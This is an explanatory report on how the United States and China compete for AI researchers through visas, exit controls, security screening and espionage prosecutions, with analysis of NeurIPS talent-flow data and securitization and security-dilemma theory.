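# Competition for AI researchers through immigration, security screening and espionage cases

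## Why do governments treat AI researchers as a security matter?

Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for AI researchers. They try to draw skilled researchers to their own companies and universities, keep them there, and stop them from taking valuable knowledge to the other side. Their tools include visas, research grants, background checks, criminal prosecutions and, in China, limits on leaving the country. Most of these tools are older than modern AI, but governments now use them on people who write code and run experiments, often alongside colleagues from the rival country.

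Governments treat AI researchers as a security matter because they believe a fairly small number of people make a large difference to how good a country's AI is. The Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that since September 15, 2026, Chinese authorities have also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security.

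### What frontier AI researchers do

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time, and frontier AI researchers help make the next ones. Much of their work is experimental. They propose a change, such as to the network's structure or the mix of training data, and test it on a small model that is cheap to train. Changes that help go on to larger tests, and a few reach the main training run, in which many thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months. Results from small models do not always hold for large ones, so researchers have to guess which will. During the main run, they also have to judge whether an odd reading is harmless or a reason to stop and return to an earlier point.

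Becoming a skilled AI researcher usually takes a first degree, often a doctorate, and then some years in a laboratory, so a government short of researchers cannot quickly train more. Doctoral students learn by doing research. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) describes graduate students and postdocs as the people who power the labs, write the code and co-author the papers. Experience with the largest training runs is especially scarce, because only a handful of companies can pay for one and university researchers cannot practice on one.

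It is hard to say how small the group of important researchers is. Technical reports on frontier models often credit hundreds of contributors, and other good engineers could presumably do much of their work. But companies and governments act as if certain individuals matter a great deal, and some of those individuals have moved between the United States and China. KrASIA, an Asian technology news site, gives the examples of Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found the AI company Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese firm Tencent and became its chief AI scientist.

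Researchers who move take with them largely tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and which papers and code do not fully record. A published paper describes the method that worked, but it seldom lists the ones that looked just as promising and failed, or explains how the team noticed that a run was going wrong. Someone who worked on the project knows these things and can save a new employer months of expensive mistakes. By contrast, American prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding over documents he had copied, which a court can examine far more easily than what someone remembers.

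Restrictions on movement affect tacit knowledge most. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," says Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a report by the broadcaster CNA. Li expects the effect to be uneven. Elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and early-stage entrepreneurs find it harder.

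Researchers can also develop tacit knowledge in their own country, which limits what a government gains by trying to contain it. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports on a study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University which found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad. If that is right, some Chinese teams have already worked out a good part of what American officials hope to keep from them. Getting the know-how from others would still save these teams time, so controlling a few people would delay them but achieve little else.

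### Securitization

Many scarce and valuable workers are not considered a security matter. Scholars of international relations use the term "securitization" for the process by which something becomes one. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, defines it as a speech act, a statement that changes a situation by being made. Someone with authority declares that a thing worth protecting faces a threat to its survival, and an audience accepts both the claim and the need for emergency measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, stresses the audience's role. Until legislators, officials or the public accept the claim, it is only a "securitizing move," which can fail.

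The three scholars placed issues on a scale. Some issues are outside politics, some are matters of ordinary public policy, and some have become security questions, for which leaders claim the right to go "beyond the established rules of the game."

If a Chinese citizen wins a place in an American doctoral program in machine learning, her visa may be a routine consular matter that interests no politician. It becomes a political issue if Congress starts to argue about how many foreign students universities should admit and how they affect wages. It becomes a security issue if a president then declares that students like her endanger the country's military position, and Congress and the courts go along with it. Consular officers can then refuse her because of the university she attended in China, without evidence about anything she has done, even though neither she nor her research has changed.

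Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, ask bluntly whether the United States is training people who will go on to build the AI of its main geopolitical rival. Simon thinks this is the wrong question. He would rather ask how much the United States has gained from Chinese students and what it would lose without them. The two questions point toward different policies for the same students.

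Talent securitization applies the same step to researchers by treating their movement and employment as a national security matter that justifies exceptional measures. The term applies whether or not the danger is real. Critics of Buzan and his colleagues have complained that the theory takes genuine threats too lightly, and theft of AI secrets does happen. Prosecuting a particular defendant under ordinary criminal law, with evidence against that person, is not exceptional in this sense, but turning people away because of their nationality is, as is forbidding a citizen who has committed no crime to travel.

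China's new exit rules show how a government responds to the public audience for its security claims. The rules' opening clause invokes sovereignty, security and development interests. In *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Beijing resident describes social media full of posts warning about the date the rules would take effect. The government tried to calm people. The internet regulator said the measures target illegal cross-border activity and leave ordinary travelers alone. Officials cited in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), a report by the state media outlet Global Times, pointed to the growing risks that Chinese citizens face abroad.

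### The security dilemma

The security dilemma arises between countries, whereas securitization takes place within one. John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbors then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues because no group can ever feel entirely secure.

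In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He contrasted this with a householder, who can bar the windows against burglars without threatening anyone else. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened every other country with a coast or colonies, whatever the British intended.

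American and Chinese security measures aimed at researchers might reinforce each other. In one possible sequence, American officials worried about leaks begin to question Chinese AI students at the border and turn some of them back. The officials consider this defensive, but their counterparts in Beijing cannot see the motive and may conclude that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI as a whole. Beijing then tells leading engineers not to travel abroad. American officials see that Beijing manages its engineers as state assets, and take this as a reason to question the next applicant harder. It would take evidence to show that events have followed this path, and each government also has its own reasons for what it does.

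Recruitment fits Jervis's description even better than exclusion does. A researcher can hold only one full-time job, so when one country hires a researcher from another, the second country loses that person, even if the first meant no harm. China kept senior AI engineers from traveling abroad, according to press reports that linked the restrictions to a fear that Western companies were poaching them.

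Jervis also explained that some states react more strongly than others mainly because they are more afraid of cooperating while the other side does not. A state that believes a single loss would be fatal has to act on the first ambiguous sign, while one that can survive being cheated has time to wait. His example was the American argument over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, and supporters thought one would be catastrophic. The reaction depends on how vulnerable leaders feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. The more firmly officials believe that AI depends on tacit knowledge held by a few people, the more dangerous each departure looks to them.

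It is also unclear what kind of game the two governments are playing. Jervis compared the Stag Hunt with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter likes cooperation best and abandons it only out of fear that another will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so players have a reason to defect even without fear. If both governments would most like researchers to move freely, their situation resembles a Stag Hunt, and reassurance could help. If each would prefer to restrict movement while the other stays open, reassurance will help much less, though Jervis noted that players who expect to meet repeatedly have more reason to cooperate.

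Taken at full strength, Simon's argument implies that the United States is in neither game, because it should stay mostly open whatever Beijing does. He holds that American research depends so heavily on openness that restrictions may well hurt it more than they hurt China. He does accept tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive fields. Simon writes for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in American foreign policy.

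### Four aims that get in each other's way

A government that worries about researchers can try to attract them, retain them, exclude those it distrusts, or punish those who take secrets. Most policies mainly serve one of these aims and have side effects on another.

| Aim | Typical measures | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attract | Work visas, grants, senior posts | Easier entry for a few people who mean to pass secrets on |
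| Retain | Permanent residence, good pay and laboratories; exit controls | Exit controls may put off people who are thinking of moving in |
| Exclude | Visa bans, background checks, limits on access to sensitive technology | Fewer recruits, and less reason for those already present to stay |
| Punish | Prosecutions for stealing trade secrets, on behalf of a company or a foreign government | Fear among innocent colleagues of the same background |

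A visa ban is meant to stop leaks, but it applies to everyone in the banned category, including people who would have come and stayed. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still doing research at American institutions when Sheehan and Zhuang checked. A ban in force before they arrived would have kept out all 100, including those 87.

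That comparison does not settle whether the ban is justified, because it measures the number of researchers, not the risk of leaks. Researchers can pass information to a foreign government while staying in the country, or go home without taking anything improper. One serious leak might also outweigh the contributions of many researchers. Someone could therefore accept every number here and still support the ban, but they would need some evidence of how often leaks come from the people it covers and how much damage those leaks do.

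Excluding a country's researchers may also push that country to become more self-reliant. Simon argues that as access to American training narrows, China tries harder to bring back researchers from abroad and to improve its own laboratories. The homegrown researchers in Hsiao's report are weak evidence for this, because China has been expanding its universities since the late 1990s, long before the recent restrictions, and would probably have trained many of these people anyway.

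Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that AI labs can keep recruiting the world's best researchers and still protect national security if they vet people according to the risk each one presents. Simon's "smart openness" would similarly keep education and basic research open by default, with safeguards around particular fields. Both proposals depend on telling risky people or fields from harmless ones, which is difficult when the valuable thing is general know-how.

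China faces a similar conflict. Exit controls help it retain engineers, but they also give a Chinese researcher in California a new factor to consider before accepting a job in Beijing or Hangzhou. The foreign scientists China hopes to attract may take the controls into account too, even though the export provision applies to citizens.

### Timeline, 2008 to 2026

- **2008:** China launches the Thousand Talents Program to recruit scientists from abroad.
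- **July 2017:** China's State Council publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **June 2018:** The United States shortens visas for some Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields.
- **November 2018:** The US Justice Department starts the China Initiative.
- **May 2020:** Proclamation 10043 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain military-linked ties.
- **February 2022:** The Justice Department ends the China Initiative.
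- **August 2022:** The CHIPS and Science Act restricts participation in foreign talent programs by federally funded researchers.
- **October 2022:** The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China and Americans' work on Chinese chipmaking.
- **October 2023:** President Biden orders agencies to ease immigration for AI experts.
- **March 2024:** US prosecutors announce charges against Linwei Ding.
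- **May 2025:** The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announces a plan to revoke Chinese students' visas.
- **September 2025:** President Trump imposes a $100,000 fee on new H-1B skilled-worker visa petitions.
- **October 2025:** China's K visa for young foreign scientists takes effect.
- **January 2026:** A jury in San Francisco convicts Ding.
- **April 2026:** China blocks Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore AI startup with Chinese roots.
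- **May 2026:** Bloomberg News reports Chinese limits on foreign travel by top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek.
- **September 2026:** China's new exit and entry rules take effect.

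## Where do leading AI researchers come from and where do they work?

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). They studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 by the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective meetings in machine learning. The 5,823 accepted papers had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of them from first degree to current employer. Of these researchers, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022 the figures were 27% and 46%.

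Ma and Yang treat the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. By that measure, 46% of the group came from China in 2022 and 57% in 2025. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China rose from 57% to 69%.

The series is older than that. The think tank MacroPolo began it with the 2019 conference, for which Sheehan and Zhuang give the main numbers. Some of the counts behind the later percentages appear in 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report in a Korean newspaper. Together they give this picture:

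| Share of NeurIPS authors sampled | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| US-origin | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| **Share of Chinese-origin researchers only** | | | |
| Work in China (retention rate) | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Work in the United States | 56% | 32% | 21% |

China gained more ground between 2019 and 2022 than in the three years after, so the shift was well under way before ChatGPT was released. The number of Chinese-origin authors had been growing for longer. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* reports around 100 in 2009, or 14% of authors, and nearly 1,000 in 2018, or about a quarter. The problem in the title is that so many of them left China.

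Much of the growth comes from the size of the Chinese university system. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produces more graduates in AI-relevant subjects than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, and that its numbers are growing faster.

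### What "30 to 1" means

Ma and Yang also published a 30:1 ratio that reporters have often misread. For every researcher with a US first degree who works in China, 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree work in the United States. The ratio compares the sizes of these two groups at one point in time and does not count how many people moved in 2025.

Ma and Yang's 30-to-1 ratio compares Chinese researchers working in the United States with American researchers working in China, classed by where they earned their first degrees. It does not count moves between the countries. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a story from an Indian news agency, nonetheless describes one researcher making "the reverse move from the United States to China" for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. The Straits Times similarly wrote of an "opposite journey". The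 mistake is understandable, since Ma and Yang themselves label the ratio as talent flows. But a Tsinghua graduate who earns a doctorate at Stanford and then returns to China for a job in Beijing has made exactly the journey that worries American officials, and she only drops out of the 30 without joining the "1", because her first degree is Chinese. A count of moves has to cover a fixed period, as Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) does for the wider AI workforce between April 2024 and September 2025.

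The same caution applies to the "net gain" of 2,145 researchers that Ma and Yang report for the United States, which built up over whole careers. Their sample included 2,300 people who took their first degree elsewhere and worked in the United States, and 155 who took theirs in the United States and worked elsewhere. China had a net loss of 1,729, with 118 researchers from abroad and 1,847 of its own working in other countries.

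The ratio fell from 46 to 1 in 2022 to about 30 to 1 in 2025, but the numbers are too small to conclude that Americans are warming to China. The 2022 ratio compares about 464 people with 10, and the 2025 ratio compares about 1,250 with about 42. Five more US-origin researchers in China in the 2022 sample would have made that year's ratio 31 to 1. Some of the 42 may also be Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then went home.

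### Where China's gain came from

Two changes raised China's share: more of the world's researchers started out there, and more of those who started there stayed. To see how much each contributed, multiply the Chinese-origin share by the retention rate, which gives the share of all researchers who both come from China and work there:

- 2022: 46% × 57% = 26.2%
- 2025: 57% × 69% = 39.3%

The rise is 13.1 points. If retention had stayed at 57%, the 11-point increase in the Chinese-origin share would have added 6.3 points (11 × 0.57). The 12-point increase in retention, applied to the new Chinese-origin share (also 57%), accounts for the other 6.8 (12 × 0.57). If the retention increase is counted first, it contributes 5.5 points and the larger origin share contributes 7.6. Either way, each change accounts for roughly half of the rise.

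The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives more exact figures for China's total share, which rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. Researchers from other countries therefore made up only about one percentage point of it in either year. In 2025, 118 of the 4,174 researchers working in China, fewer than 3%, had earned their first degree abroad.

American visa rules can influence whether Chinese graduates leave home, but have little effect on how many China produces. If Chinese graduates had kept leaving at the 2022 rate, China would still have reached about 34% of the total. Ma and Yang think a larger share stayed because Chinese AI companies offered more jobs and US visas became harder to get, though their count cannot separate the two effects.

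The US share fell by 12.2 points. Only 2.5 of those points came from Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, who went from 14.7% of the whole sample to 12.2%. The other 9.7 points came from researchers of other origins, and the largest change was among US-origin researchers, who fell from 20% of the sample to 13%. These are shares of a conference that has grown, so the number of Americans may not have fallen.

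American AI research relies more on Chinese-origin researchers than it did in 2022. They made up about 32% of leading AI researchers working in the United States that year and 36% in 2025. In the 2025 sample, they outnumbered US-origin researchers working in the United States by about 1,250 to 1,214.

### Those who stayed and those who never left

Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample of 675 authors were working in 2025. Of these, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

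If these 100 people are a fair sample of all such researchers, the true share who stayed is probably between about 79% and 92%. That range includes the stay rate of around 90% that Sheehan and Zhuang describe as normal for Chinese doctoral graduates in the past, so the data don't clearly show an exodus, though they don't rule out a modest rise in departures. A loss of 13% over six years is a little over 2% a year.

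Forty-one of the 87 worked at American companies, 40 were professors, and the other six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. In a headcount, Yang counts the same as a colleague who left to do routine work, so critics of American openness are somewhat justified in looking past the average.

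In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution identified 356 authors on the seven main papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors and officials in January 2025. They could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

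The home-trained share would be 41% if all 85 missing authors had foreign experience, and 65% if none had. Either figure would show that a company can build frontier models with many people who never studied or worked in an American laboratory.

Foreign experience still seems to matter at DeepSeek. Of the 31 core team members who appear on all seven papers, only ten have purely Chinese careers. Johnston and Zegart identified 80 authors with some US affiliation, who averaged 4,108 citations, more than any other group in the pool. Most of the 80 now work in China. Among all authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

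Johnston and Zegart see this as a failure by the United States to retain researchers. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because everyone in their sample had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, and such people are more likely to live in China. A study of a California company's staff would find that most of its Chinese-origin employees had "chosen" America, and it would be no better a guide to what Chinese researchers do in general.

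Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already reached the United States, Johnston and Zegart studied people who had worked with DeepSeek, and Ma and Yang counted everyone at a conference, including many newcomers. Their results can all be true at once. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers publish at the conference, and 320 of them are based in the United States. Over three years, 7% of the 320 leave, about the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, and about 300 remain. Meanwhile, another 1,000 Chinese graduates start to publish, 125 of them in the United States. The country now has about 425 of the 2,000. Its share has fallen from 32% to 21%, as it did in Ma and Yang's data, even though it kept nearly all of the original 320 and its total rose. DeepSeek can recruit from the 875 newcomers who are elsewhere, mostly in China.

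The numbers in that example are invented, but they illustrate how the change probably happened. New Chinese researchers are far more numerous than before, and the United States attracts a smaller fraction of them. It has not lost many established ones.

### Singapore, South Korea and Europe

Some smaller countries have gained as well. Singapore employed 271 of the researchers in the 2025 sample, compared with 312 in the United Kingdom. Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th among the institutions where these researchers work, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. South Korea's KAIST, a science and technology university, rose from 15th to third, behind Peking and Tsinghua Universities. South Korea keeps 77% of its own researchers, a higher share than China, but it still produces more of the sample's researchers (5.7%) than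 it employs (4.7%).

Europe's record is worse on most measures. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top institutions, and that Europe kept only 60% of its own researchers, compared with 89% for the United States. The share of researchers who came from Europe fell from 7.2% to 6.4%, but 6.9% of the sample worked there, so Europe took in slightly more people than it lost. Ma and Yang agree that it has become a little more attractive as a workplace. The share who came from India fell from 6.2% to 4%, and no Indian institution made the ranking in either year.

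### How good is the measure?

The Carnegie numbers all come from one conference, NeurIPS, and cover only authors whose careers are on record. Researchers enter their own career histories on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to receive papers. Ma and Yang processed these histories with AI coding tools and had people check the results. They could use the histories of about 40% of authors. If researchers in one country fill in their histories more carefully than those in another, the count will overrepresent the first country.

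Other data suggest that this has not distorted the comparison of workplaces much. The Economist counted first authors at the same conference and found 2,152 working in China and 1,810 in the United States, according to a table in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. That is a ratio of 1.19 to 1, the same as in Ma and Yang's totals.

Where researchers come from is less certain. The Economist found that half of those presenting papers in 2025 had started out in China, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* repeats that figure. Ma and Yang put the share of authors at 57%. Both figures could be right, because presenters and authors are not quite the same people. If the true share for authors is also closer to half, China's gain owes less to its larger supply of graduates and more to retention.

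The sample also changed between editions. The 2022 edition used a random sample, which the published percentages imply was a little over 3,000 people, while the 2025 edition used everyone with a complete history. Chance alone cannot explain the 12-point rise in retention, because the margin of error on the 2022 figure, which is based on 1,460 Chinese-origin researchers, is only about 2.5 points. Differences between people with complete histories and people without them could explain some of the rise.

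The figures for 2022 also differ between sources. Sheehan and Zhuang say that 42% of that year's researchers worked at US institutions and 28% at Chinese ones, while Ma and Yang give 46% and 27%. The American share has since fallen by 8 points from the lower figure or 12 points from the higher one. With either starting point, the United States led in 2022 and trails now, but the size of the fall is uncertain by a few points.

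The country where a researcher earned a first degree is a rough guide to origin, and nationality may differ from both. Kaiming He, a computer scientist who led influential work on neural networks at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and is now a professor at MIT, counts as Chinese-origin because he studied at Tsinghua. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent computer scientist, grew up in Sichuan but would count as American because she went to college at Princeton. The method works tolerably for large groups, but it doesn't measure citizenship, which is the basis for visa and export rules.

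A bigger problem is that the people who write conference papers are not the same group as the people who build frontier models. Nine of the ten highest-ranked institutions in 2025 were universities. Google had fallen from first in 2022 to seventh, and Microsoft and Meta had left the top ten. These companies probably still have good researchers, but they have more reason than before to keep their best methods secret, and a researcher who stops publishing is no longer counted. Since most of the largest AI companies are American, the method probably understates the American position at the frontier, though the size of the error is unknown.

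The limited data on staff at American frontier labs is consistent with a heavy reliance on researchers from China. 凤凰网 cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. It also cites a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China. These figures are far apart, and neither uses the Carnegie definition of origin, but they show that Carnegie's figure of 36% for US-based conference authors is a poor substitute for data on a given company's staff.

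### Will researchers stay scarce?

Counting researchers assumes that skilled people will remain the main constraint on building AI. This has become less certain because AI systems now do a good deal of research themselves.

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has tested how far models can replace its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. In October the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The following month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

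All six, even those two, fell short of the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. In the same month, Mollick (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with important gaps in many of them.

Epoch's work differs from running a frontier lab, and a model might do better at experiments with a clear score than at writing reports. But much of senior researchers' value comes from their judgment, which is harder to score. Someone still has to decide which of a hundred promising small experiments deserves an expensive test. The labor of running those experiments, done largely by students and junior engineers, will probably stop being scarce first.

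If so, it is harder for governments to judge the value of admitting students, the group they most often admit or turn away. A doctoral student who arrives in 2026 will finish in about 2031, and nobody can say with confidence how much a newly trained researcher will add by then. A government that excludes students may be giving up less than the past record suggests. But today's senior researchers were once students, and a country that stops training people because machines can do the junior work may later lack senior researchers, if it still needs them.

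Automating AI research could also shift the advantage between countries. A company with more chips can run more automated researchers at once, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that the United States has a major edge in chips, so China's growing supply of graduates would count for less. But if a lab comes to depend on a few dozen people who know how to direct thousands of AI agents, each of them will know more that a rival would want, and officials may watch them more closely than they watch researchers now.

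## How does US visa policy admit or exclude AI researchers?

The United States has no visa specifically for AI researchers, so they enter through general categories for students, skilled workers and immigrants. Congress wrote most of the rules for these categories before AI mattered to governments. Since 2018, presidents have added restrictions, some meant to prevent leaks to China and others to protect American workers from foreign competition. The two kinds of restriction affect different people and need different evidence to justify them.

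### One student's path

Suppose Chen, a Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from Zhejiang University, wins a place in an American doctoral program in machine learning in 2026. She applies at a US consulate for an F-1, the visa for full-time students, which has no annual cap. Under section 214(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, the officer interviewing her must assume that she wants to immigrate unless she convinces him that she will leave after her studies. An applicant who admits that she hopes to stay can therefore be refused a visa, even though American officials often complain that Chinese students take their training home.

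A consular officer can also put a researcher's visa application on hold and ask Washington for a security opinion, a procedure known as Visas Mantis. The FBI and other agencies then check the applicant's background and the sensitivity of her field. These checks have no deadline. Congressional auditors found in early 2004 that science students and scholars waited 67 days on average. By that November the average was about 15 days, so the wait depended a good deal on how the agencies organized the work. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars anyone an officer reasonably believes is coming to break the laws on exporting sensitive technology or information. An applicant who is refused has almost no way to appeal, because American courts rarely review consular decisions. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this limit on review in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024).

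A visa only lets a student travel to the US border, where another officer can question her, cancel the visa and send her back, usually with a five-year ban on returning. She faces the same risk each time she returns from a trip abroad. Since June 2018, consular officers have been able to limit visas for Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one year instead of the usual five. A student can stay in the country after her visa expires, as long as she remains in good standing. But if she then flies home for a funeral, she needs a new visa to return, and another security check could keep her out for a semester.

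Chen graduates in about 2031 and can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign graduates take jobs related to their degrees while keeping their student status. Graduates in science and engineering can add two more years if their employer checks its workers' eligibility through a federal database. OPT has no cap or lottery. Chen would lose her status if she spent too long unemployed, and the government can revoke her visa on security grounds during this period. For some jobs, her employer may need an export license before she can use controlled technology.

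To stay longer, Chen will probably need an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The annual cap is 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). The extra 20,000 are for holders of American master's degrees and doctorates, so she qualifies. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the cap, but AI companies have to enter their candidates in a lottery each spring.

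Until recently every candidate in the lottery had the same chance. In February 2026 the administration began to favor higher-paid applicants, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), which reports on a Congressional Research Service assessment. The government sorts jobs into four wage levels and enters a candidate four times at the top level but only once at the bottom. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed this system, it estimated the chance of selection at about 61% for the top level and 15% for the bottom. If those odds held for each of the three lotteries that OPT usually allows, a candidate would have a 94% chance of winning at least one at the top level (1 − 0.39³) and a 39% chance at the bottom (1 − 0.85³). Large AI companies generally pay enough to reach the upper levels, but a small startup that offers shares in place of salary may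 not.

Chen could avoid the lottery with an O-1A, the visa for people of "extraordinary ability" in science and some other fields. Unless she has won a major international prize, she must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include important original contributions, scholarly articles, judging other people's work and high pay. The O-1A has no cap, lasts up to three years and is renewable. A new graduate with a few influential papers and some experience as a conference reviewer has a reasonable case, so the strongest researchers depend least on the lottery.

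The last step is permanent residence, or a green card. Congress set aside about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for family members, and people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of them, or 9,800. Chen counts against China's share even if she has since become a Canadian citizen. In October 2025 the State Department was taking up cases from Chinese-born applicants who had joined the queue for leading researchers by December 2022, a wait of nearly three years, or the queue for other holders of advanced degrees by March 2021, a wait of about four and a half years. Chen's employer can usually keep renewing her H-1B while she waits.

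Green card applicants also face a political test that students and temporary workers do not. The law excludes most members of a Communist party, and former members of China's ruling party generally must have left at least five years before applying. There are exceptions for people who joined as children or had to join to get a job or other essentials. Some Chinese students join the party at university to help their careers, and may have to explain that decision to an American immigration officer 15 years later.

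### Proclamation 10043

Chen probably would not have got past the first step if she had gone to Beihang University, an aerospace and engineering school in Beijing. Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on May 29, 2020, bars certain Chinese citizens from entering on student (F) or exchange (J) visas for graduate study or research. It took effect on June 1 and exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and the spouses of American citizens.

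The State Department first decides whether a Chinese institution "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, which the proclamation defines as China's effort to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. The officer then asks whether the applicant receives money from that institution, or studies, works or does research there, or ever has. The officer needs no evidence that the applicant has done anything wrong. People in fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion are exempt, which covers a historian from Beihang but is unlikely to cover anyone in machine learning.

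The State Department has never published its list of institutions. Outsiders infer from refusals that students have reported that the list includes the "Seven Sons of National Defence," a group of universities with close ties to the defense industry. The group includes Beihang, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing Institute of Technology. Students from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications have also reported refusals.

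Officials have not explained the secrecy in detail. A plausible reason is that publishing the list would help applicants hide their connections and let Chinese institutions move sensitive work to places not on it. This reason is less convincing because the Commerce Department already publishes a list of foreign organizations subject to export restrictions, which includes all seven of these universities. The secrecy also prevents students from finding out whether they are eligible before they pay for tests and applications, and American professors from knowing whether students they have just accepted will be able to come.

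Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the ban could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year, out of about 19,000 who would normally start science and engineering programs. They had to guess which universities were on the list, and they did not count AI students separately. Refusals were lower, at 1,964 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021. That figure probably understates how many people the ban deters, because the pandemic was still disrupting travel and students who expect a refusal often don't apply.

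Proclamation 10043 applies until a president ends it. President Biden kept it for his whole term, and President Trump has not announced an end to it since returning to office.

Proclamation 10043 covers only F student visas and J exchange visas, which leaves a large gap. A Chinese graduate of Beihang University who earns a doctorate in Toronto cannot come to Stanford as a postdoc on a J visa, but an American AI company can still sponsor him for an H-1B or an O-1. He would face an ordinary security review and could work on far more valuable technology than he would have seen at Stanford. The government may reasonably think that someone with a foreign doctorate and a corporate sponsor is easier to assess than a new graduate, but a rule meant to protect technology would normally be strictest where the technology is most sensitive.

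### The plan to revoke Chinese students' visas

On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields." He also promised closer scrutiny of new applicants from China and Hong Kong. About 277,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States in the 2023–24 academic year. Rubio did not define "connections" or "critical fields." The party has about 100 million members, so a broad reading of "connections" could cover anyone with a relative in the party, and almost any list of critical fields would include AI.

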